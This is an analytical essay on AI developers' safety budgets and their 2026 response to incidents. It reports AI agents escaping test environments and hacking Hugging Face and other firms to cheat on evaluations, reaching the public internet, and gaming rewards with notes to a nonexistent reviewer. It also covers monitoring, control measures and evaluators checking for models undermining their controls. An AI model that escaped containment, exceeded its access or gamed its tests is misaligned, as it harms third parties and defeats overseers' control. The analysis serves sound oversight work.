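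Credits also cost a developer less than their face value, at least when it has spare chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute to serve its paying customers. At that ratio, $100 million in credits would use about $15 million of compute, though Mythos Preview may well have cost more to run than the average model. If the chips would otherwise have served paying customers, Anthropic lost closer to the full $100 million.

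### Many flaws and few fixes

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic was also scanning open-source projects itself, and it publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and judged 94% of those real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629.

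VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on software flaws, thinks this is a poor return. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. But Anthropic's total of fixes rose by about 200 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. Garrity had already complained in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger and the total did not match. Maintainers have fixed 4% of the reported flaws according to the ledger and 12% according to Anthropic's total. The criticism holds either way, but only the ledger supports the claim that fixes have stalled.

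Garrity also suspects that duplicates in the ledger have increased because other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Anthropic says many were duplicates of its own findings. Such duplicates reflect badly on its record-keeping, but they don't show that other people found the flaws first.

Maintainers also judged many of the flaws to be less serious than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

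In Anthropic's defence, these counts leave out what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as its models find them, and that some maintainers asked it to slow down. Its paying customers moved faster, using Claude to fix more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of Claude Security's public launch. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they were repairing their own code.

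The form of the pledge probably contributed to the problem, because credits pay for a model to scan code or draft a repair but not for a person to decide whether the repair is safe. OpenAI's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, pairs its models with reviewers from the security firm Trail of Bits, who help to test patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues across 65 projects and 458 patches accepted by maintainers, or about one accepted patch for every four issues. That is twice Glasswing's better rate, but the comparison is loose. OpenAI worked with far fewer projects, and it counts patches when maintainers accept them, while Anthropic counts them only when maintainers release them.

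OpenAI's $1 billion could run into the same shortage of people. The Next Web points out that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers".

### New resources or product development?

Neither programme does much to make the developer's own models safer, so a company should not count the credits towards its safety share. The credits use compute that would otherwise serve customers, and they are unlikely to increase the compute an alignment team gets.

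Much of this spending looks like product development. Anthropic was already testing Claude Security in February, before Glasswing began. When the free credits run out, Glasswing's members pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million it writes. OpenAI used its announcement to promote more than 35 products and services for large companies, and its subsidy puts its models inside utilities and banks that may later become customers. Both firms were preparing to sell shares, which gave them another reason to look responsible. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's skill in security to its general ability with code, so the underlying research was not safety work.

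Still, unlike in an ordinary product launch, Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for two months while a limited group used it to repair their systems, and rivals could have used that time to win its customers. The cash also went to organisations that owe Anthropic nothing in return. Both programmes have given defenders resources, but safety teams inside the two companies have gained little, except perhaps those working on misuse filters, which Anthropic needed before it could sell the model widely.

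### Does extra safety work replace a company's own?

If safety work is profitable up to a point, a profit-seeking company will fund it up to that point without encouragement. Some people who fund or do safety research conclude from this that additional work of the same kind achieves little. Suppose a developer wants 10 units of protection against jailbreaks, and a charity pays for research that supplies 4 free. The developer can now buy 6 and spend the savings on capability research. Its customers still get 10 units, and the charity has in effect subsidised the developer.

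The argument assumes that companies know how much safety is worth to them and spend that much. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and managers who base each budget on last year's can spend less than the profitable amount for years. OpenAI's rush to improve its security after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that it had been spending less than was in its own commercial interest. When a company spends too little even by its own standards, outside work can add to the total amount of safety work.

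The argument that outside safety work frees money for capability research also assumes that outside work replaces work done inside the company. A published jailbreak filter might replace some of it, but a new test that reveals a flaw gives the company more to fix. Even when a safety team does save money, its head may be able to move people to another safety problem before anyone claims the savings for capability research.

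The level of safety that is profitable can also change, because accidents make customers and governments demand more. Some advocates of the argument therefore worry that preventing small, visible accidents removes the warnings that would have led to stronger laws. Relying on such warnings is risky because people would have to suffer the small accidents, those accidents would have to come before a catastrophic one, and governments would have to respond well.

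Displacement is most plausible for work that several companies would do within months anyway, such as filters, reliability and routine security. It can still matter who does this work, because someone with a target to meet may train a model until it passes a test for deception, which could teach it to hide deception better.

### Work without a buyer

Some safety work is underfunded because it brings in little revenue. This includes research on controlling models far more capable than today's, since nobody can buy the results yet. It also includes tests for behaviour that customers will never see, and limits on designs that make models cheaper to run but harder to monitor. A customer may insist on a misuse filter, but few will press a developer to ban other customers who break its rules.

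Work that protects people who are not customers is also underfunded, especially when it depends on human labour. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 open-source projects. If it had divided its $4 million in cash equally among them, each would have received less than $6,000 to pay someone to check the reports and fix the code.

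## How incidents in 2026 moved staff and compute to safety

No customer pays a developer to watch a model that is still in training. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored only the internal work it considered most dangerous. Months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, employees warned Brockman and other executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training, according to a New York Times report cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The large transfers of staff and compute came only after the break-in.

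### What OpenAI moved

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder, which turned out to be OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), an agent had worked out that Hugging Face hosted the test answers and broke in to cheat. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra.

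Immediately after the breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could safely restart. An OpenAI speaker said at a security conference in August that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to prevent a repeat, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). OpenAI later halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest run on hold, and it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over safety, though it kept working on customer products and some other research.

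In late September, OpenAI reported that agents had again escaped and reached the public internet, the first such case since it tightened its controls. It had just paused training of its latest models for a second time and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

That month Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training to safety work, including monitoring. This appears to be the largest shift of compute to safety that any developer has disclosed. The share is several times the 1% to 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received, and OpenAI's total compute is now far larger. Developers rarely disclose where compute for safety comes from. Because this compute came from training, the shift should slow capability research as well as help safety work.

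The 5% to 10% figure probably refers to all of OpenAI's compute, but Chen's words, as Newsroom America summarises them, could also refer to a smaller total. If the figure does refer to all compute, and research still uses about half of that, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, research lost between a tenth and a fifth of its compute. Chen also didn't say how much compute safety had before, so its share could now be anything above 5%.

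### How far the monitoring overhead goes

OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead applies only to inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training then adjusts it towards the attempts that scored best. Monitoring applies to the attempts, so if a run used 100 units of compute, 60 of them for attempts, monitoring would add about 12 units (20% of 60).

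The rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since the August finding, they have also covered every use of Astra with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring and did not say what share of its total compute it now monitors.

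That missing number determines how much of the 5% to 10% was left for other safety work. The following invented cases assume OpenAI had 100 units of compute and moved 5 to 10 of them.

| Inference under monitoring | Compute for monitoring | Left for other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2 units | 3 to 8 units |
| 25 units | 5 units | 0 to 5 units |
| 40 units | 8 units | 0 to 2 units |

In the last case, monitoring would use more compute than the lower estimate of the whole transfer. Alignment researchers might then have gained nothing from the largest known transfer of compute to safety. But OpenAI was already monitoring some work before July, so some of the monitoring compute didn't come out of the transfer, and the amount left over is probably a little larger than the table suggests.

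Safety teams also benefited when OpenAI moved its Astra research to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, so safety researchers could resume work on Astra while some capability researchers were still waiting. Percentages of staff or compute would not show this benefit.

### Anthropic's spring effort and its November delay

Anthropic had started moving people before the summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. By spring, staff were building new training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than they could check them. In April the company paused all changes to these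 environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and removed those until they were fixed.

That month Anthropic's security team also began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, with authority to override other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (a model's initial training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer.

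After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had moved a large number of people to security in the spring, but it acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that it did not need to slow down. The Next Web reports that the company cited a 186-page risk report, which called a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. But at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports both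 statements. They don't strictly contradict each other, since much of the company's training presumably continued, but anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models. According to Mathur, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They made up about 2% of the company's September workforce, but Glass.ai had found just 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic in March. Even if Glass.ai missed half of them, the new transfers were large compared with the existing teams.

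Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait uses little compute, but it delays capability teams' access to each new research tool.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead. The delay would also free the compute intended for pretraining, but safety work would benefit only if Anthropic gave it some of that compute.

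Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the company's November decision to delay. In September, though, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had been convinced AI development must slow by the Hugging Face break-in, which was a rival's accident, and by how much AI was speeding up its own development. He thought every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

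### Four developers with escaped models

By late September, four developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates.

| Developer | What its models did | Announced response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (disclosed 21 July) | Escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Two pauses in training, 5% to 10% of compute and a quarter of production engineers moved |
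| Anthropic (30 July) | Broke into three organisations after a testing error left them online | Some training paused for weeks, then a six-week delay and over 100 staff moved |
| Meta (5 August) | Broke into another company after a similar error | No known pause or transfer |
| Google (18 September) | Broke into three companies during a test in May | No known pause or transfer |

OpenAI had the most serious break-in and moved the most resources, which is consistent with companies responding to danger they have seen. Exposure to an incident explains the rest of the table less well. Anthropic, Meta and Google had broadly similar incidents, in which models under test reached real systems, yet only Anthropic is known to have slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta.

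The difference between Anthropic and the other two developers fits identity theory, since staff elsewhere might be quicker to blame the testing company and move on. Anthropic's spring effort also fits the theory, because it came before any public embarrassment.

However, Google and Meta may have moved people without saying so. Google disclosed its break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. A company that presents itself as careful also has more reason to publicise a pause. Anthropic had an unusually strong commercial motive to tighten security in April. Besides protecting the public, it was protecting its most valuable product, Mythos Preview, which thieves would want to steal.

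Identity also does not explain what happened in August, when OpenAI announced a halt while Anthropic was still arguing that it did not need one. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* takes the view that Anthropic had neglected safety less than other developers, but had still done less than was in its own business interest over the next few months to a year. If that is right, Anthropic's strong safety identity had not even raised its safety spending to the profitable level.

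### Pressure from employees

After the break-ins, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result.

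The timing gives that view limited support. The letter was a response to the break-ins, and OpenAI had stopped some research runs immediately after its own break-in. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, but neither company is known to have paused. The letter is also hard to call pressure from below, because Amodei, two other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The signatories asked for rules that would bind everyone, which a company can support without slowing down alone.

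Resignations may have had more effect, because a company loses people it needs. OpenAI lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff, according to The Next Web. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Days later Amodei published the September essay. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down on its own. Anthropic's only firm unilateral commitment was to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

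By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying a model on its own. Staff may have contributed to this, but so may a change in the company's finances. Investors might have offered less for its shares if it had announced the delay before the share sale. It announced the delay 11 days after the listing, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but notes that at other times circumstances force it to act.

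Employee pressure is least convincing as an explanation for the shift at OpenAI. Staff there had warned executives about monitoring for months before the breach, with little visible result. Their warnings carried much more weight after the breach proved them right. Anthropic's leaders already shared many of their staff's worries, and employee pressure probably made it easier for them to act.

### Search after a failure

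This sequence fits Cyert and March's theory that firms look for solutions when a problem comes up, try the simplest ones first, search more widely if those fail, and stop once results are acceptable again.

OpenAI began with the test environments its models had escaped from, then expanded a monitoring system it already had. After agents escaped again, it paused more training and reviewed records of agent activity going back to January. Chen said the known cases from May and June all involved the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. If he was right, the company had found and corrected a specific fault. The theory suggests that managers who believe this will soon feel able to return to other goals.

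The theory does not explain everything OpenAI did. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the finding about Astra supports this. A test result had triggered the company's safety framework even though nothing had gone wrong with Astra.

### How attention faded at NASA

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied drug companies, which have to balance the safety of their products against the need for new ones. They describe a cycle in which a serious error tends to make an organisation concentrate on safety. As time passes without another, goals such as efficiency and innovation regain priority, the organisation forgets some of what it learned, and the risk of a serious error rises again.

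The best-known example is the American space shuttle. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA stopped flights for 32 months and created a new safety office at its headquarters. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew before Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported later that year, found that many of the conditions behind the first accident had returned. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA had handed much of the daily work to a contractor. Managers were under pressure to build the International Space Station on schedule. The safety organisation depended on resources from the shuttle programme it was supposed to check and could do little detailed analysis of its own. NASA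 had kept its safety offices, but they had little influence when engineers became worried about Columbia.

Small failures had not kept NASA alert. Before a piece of foam made the hole in Columbia's wing, foam had come off shuttle fuel tanks on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

AI developers may forget more slowly than NASA did, because they get more frequent reminders from their models. Anthropic's monitoring already sends some records to human reviewers every week. Regular near misses could help a safety team defend its budget, since the team would have something to show for its work. But managers could also get used to them, as NASA's managers got used to falling foam. After seeing hundreds of harmless alerts, a manager may wonder why the company uses so much compute to produce them.

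Attention could also fade much faster at a company that releases a new model every few months. Most of Anthropic's reassigned teams had qualified to return to their old work within about three months of the April effort. They returned because they had met their targets, not because anyone had forgotten the danger. However, the July disclosures showed that the targets were incomplete.

### The work that gained

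Monitoring, containment and the protection of models from theft gained the most staff and compute. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Efforts to repair training environments that reward cheating came next. To test how much such environments matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's released models did not go as far.

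Much of this work helps a developer keep building stronger models. OpenAI could restart a paused run only after securing and monitoring it, so the researchers waiting for the run had reason to want the monitoring finished. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. That gives monitoring powerful supporters inside OpenAI, much as the ban on selling Mythos-class models without safeguards gave misuse filters supporters at Anthropic.

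It is less clear that research on controlling far more capable models benefited. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* predicts that both companies will put substantial resources into short- and medium-term alignment for a while, but leaves open whether any of this will become well-aimed long-term work. Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it on the alignment problem, which was also the Superalignment team's plan. Compute spent on such a system would count as investment in safety under that plan, but the system could also speed up capability research.

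### Signs that the gains will last

Chen has already said that OpenAI will not take itself far off the frontier, which limits what it will give up. The 5% to 10% shift will therefore come under most pressure when OpenAI starts its next very large training run, or when a rival's model begins to win its customers. If safety teams keep the compute through such a period, it has become part of their ordinary budget. Outsiders could know this only if OpenAI published the share again and stated the total.

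The compute spent on monitoring rises automatically with the amount of work monitored, so it is harder to erode than a fixed grant of compute. But the monitoring overhead would be a poor sign on its own, because a fall from 20% to 10% could mean that OpenAI had built more efficient monitors or that it was watching less carefully. It would be more useful to know which runs the monitors cover and how often an alert stops one. Pachocki warns that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, so a constant overhead could also provide less protection each year.

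OpenAI's safety work will keep the staff it gained only if the company hires permanent security staff to replace the borrowed production engineers when they return to their old jobs. Otherwise, the transfer was a temporary fix. The same applies to the senior people Anthropic moved in November. Their old teams will want them back when pretraining begins, and they are harder to replace than most.

Anthropic's next compute figures should show whether safety's share has risen above the 6% it reported for one week in July. The best comparison would use a week after pretraining has started, because without a large run the share rises even if safety work gets no more compute. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

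## Ways to protect a safety budget

OpenAI and Anthropic moved people and compute to safety work within weeks in 2026, and they could move them back just as fast. A company that wanted to prevent this could promise its safety teams a fixed budget, or make other units depend on their work. Outsiders could also monitor the budget, or governments could set rules for it.

### A fixed share

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that AI developers should spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on making AI safe and ensuring its ethical use, as Gan notes. Under such a rule, a safety team would not have to justify its funding each year, and its head would not need a powerful sponsor. The team's budget would also grow with the company's R&D budget.

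The proposed share is far above current practice. A third of Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, compared with the earlier rough estimate of $360 million for safety.

How much compute safety needs to reach a given share of R&D also depends on where the extra compute comes from. Suppose a company has 100 units and gives 50 to capability research, 5 to safety and 45 to customers. If the extra compute comes from capability research, safety reaches a third of R&D at about 18 units. If it comes from the customers' share, total R&D grows, so safety needs 25 units.

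Even when a rule sets the size of a safety budget, managers can still argue about what counts as safety work. A capability team could describe its reliability work as safety research, which would bring the company closer to a one-third target without changing the work itself. OpenAI's 20% pledge had a similar weakness, since nobody had fixed the schedule or said which teams' work would count.

A company could also spend the full share on actual safety work and learn little from it. If a safety team's compute rises fivefold in a year, the easiest way to use it is to run larger versions of existing experiments, even if the team is mainly short of good researchers or ideas. Leaving chips idle would invite other teams to ask for them. Once the company reaches the one-third share, executives can also cite it to refuse any request for more.

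### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan uses the economic model mentioned earlier to examine whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers an imagined 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The developer starts with the 50, 5 and 45 units from the example above, and its total compute doubles every six months.

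The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Half of this danger builds up with time, because a model in use has repeated chances to cause harm, and half comes from each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share:

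speed of safety learning = ½ + ½√(s/5)

Here s is safety's percentage of all compute, and learning speed is 1 at the starting share of 5%. Doubling the share to 10% raises the speed by only about a fifth. At 18%, which would satisfy Bengio's proposal if the extra compute came from capability research, learning would be about 45% faster than at 5%.

A regulator then looks for the safest division of compute within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The results below assume that all the extra compute comes from the customers' share.

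| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through the capability gains | 51% |

Early research helps most because its results reduce the danger from every later model. Customers also lose less early on, when there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. The two results look different, but in both cases the policy removes about half of the accumulated danger. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe as

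P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the total danger over the period. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

Each unit of compute taken from capability research instead reduces the danger by about 25% more, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research would free up at the end. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they could use more than about 64% of all compute once the period is over. Otherwise some compute should come from capability research too, although under these limits that lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

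The answer also depends on the share of compute that already goes to capability research. If that share is above 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute in any case. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

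These figures come from a scenario. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. The main results assume that the danger ends after the 18 months. Without that assumption, one of the fixed allocations leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model also leaves out competition for budget inside the company. Its developer has no aims of its own, and the regulator can see and enforce every allocation, so nobody relabels other work as safety work. Gan does consider safety research that also makes models more capable. A regulator who fixed the shares without knowing about this effect could end up with a chance of catastrophe almost six percentage points higher than one who knew. Without the effect, fixing the shares in advance raises that chance by at most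 0.15 points. Deciding what counts as safety work may therefore matter more than knowing exactly how productive it is.

Amodei argued in September that investing in safety was no longer enough and that safety work also needed time to catch up. Gan's model partly supports this. If nine-tenths of safety learning depended only on time, slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to reduce the danger, however much compute customers could use afterwards.

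### A charge on training runs

A company could also charge its capability teams for each training run and give the proceeds to safety work. With a 10% charge, a run that used 20 units of compute would give safety teams another 2 units. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised a similar idea, an economy-wide tax on AI chips to fund safety research. OpenAI's monitoring overhead already works somewhat like a charge, but it supports only one kind of safety work.

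Under this system, safety teams would get more compute when the developer does a large run, which usually takes compute from other research. Capability researchers would also have to account for the charge when deciding how large a run to propose.

If c is the charge as a fraction of capability compute, safety's share of research compute is

c / (1 + c)

Anthropic's 6% safety share is equivalent to a charge of about 6.4%. Raising the share to a third would require a charge of 50%, which capability teams would surely oppose.

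Teams could also avoid the charge. Besides training, Dean and Larsen count experiments, preparing data and running models internally to help with either as capability work. If the company charged only for training runs, teams would have a reason to do more of this other work. A charge on all capability work would be harder to avoid, but would need the kind of records that Dean and Larsen propose.

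The income would also stop at bad times. When OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, a safety team funded by such charges would have lost compute just as its work became urgent. The team's head might also hesitate to recommend cancelling a run that funded half the team's experiments.

### Making a launch wait

A safety framework can bar a company from training or releasing a model until certain safeguards are ready. Product managers then want the safety work finished, and may lend the safety team engineers or back its requests for compute. Based on the earlier estimate of what a delay would now cost Anthropic, finishing a new model's safeguards a day sooner could be worth about $18 million. Relaxing the requirement enough to launch a day sooner would be worth the same, so the requirement protects safety work only if it is hard to change.

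Most published safety frameworks leave a lot open to argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover companies' promises, whether or not they kept them, and Anthropic has since dropped its central commitment to pause.

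The wording on pauses is the weakest point for safety budgets. Most of the companies said only that they "may consider" pausing development, or would do so "as appropriate", and many did not make clear who would make the final decision. A product manager who expects to win an argument over pausing has little reason to pay for safeguards. Many companies also promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

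Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reaches a given score on a dangerous task, for example, its safeguards must block a given proportion of attacks. They also want companies to do most of the preparation before the final training run, including predicting which safeguards the model will need. This would shorten delays, but a safety team asking for compute at that stage has fewer allies, because no launch depends on its work yet. Making this preparation a condition of starting the training run would give capability researchers a reason to support the team earlier.

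Even a strict condition helps only the work it names. If a framework requires misuse filters, managers will fund filters, and research on controlling much more capable models will need money from elsewhere. But stopping a training run can also free people for other work. Amodei said that Anthropic's voluntary delay of pretraining had helped it move more staff to security and monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

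### A safety authority with its own money

The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted NASA's safety staff to stop depending on the shuttle programme for their resources. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical requirements for the shuttle and decide on exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

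At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a safety unit that reported to the board and got its budget from it. Research executives could not cut the unit's budget to finish a model, and a product manager who wanted an exception would have to ask someone with no launch date to meet.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how business pressure can weaken safety work. Boeing cut back many safety activities around a new system on its 737 MAX 8 airliner, arguing to regulators that the system had already worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The paper's recommendations include senior safety posts and incentives for people who habitually look for faults.

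Few AI developers had written anything like this into their frameworks by 2025. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of twelve companies, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the companies also scored zero on internal audit.

Money alone would not be enough for a safety unit that needed compute. A company short of chips has none to sell to its safety unit, and sending an unreleased model to a rented data centre could expose it to theft. The board would have to reserve chips as well as money, and specify how powerful the chips must be. Otherwise the unit might get the oldest hardware, as Superalignment's researchers said they did.

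An independent unit can also lose touch with the work it checks, or start treating procedures as the goal. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often carry out the routines of risk management without reducing any risk. A secure budget could make this worse, because the unit would not have to show results to keep it. The unit's independence would also depend on the independence of the board that funded it.

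### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can make it more embarrassing for a developer to neglect its safety budget, even though they do not control that budget. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

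Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is examining alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded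 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers say OpenAI has not provided it. One of them told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

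An evaluator could help a safety researcher whose request for compute was refused, much as outside boards helped university units when budgets were tight. But at OpenAI, a researcher who was not on the approved list could not discuss the refusal with Apollo without the company knowing. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

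METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and says evaluators will examine such material and report their conclusions. METR might therefore be able to check whether safety's share of compute was really 6%. However, neither company has announced an assessment of how it divides its resources. Amodei has said that evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), but they can't do this for a safety budget unless the company has committed to one.

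Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, who may want to be invited back. METR can risk offending the companies more than most evaluators can, because it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. In November it published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which added to concern about how quickly the company was moving.

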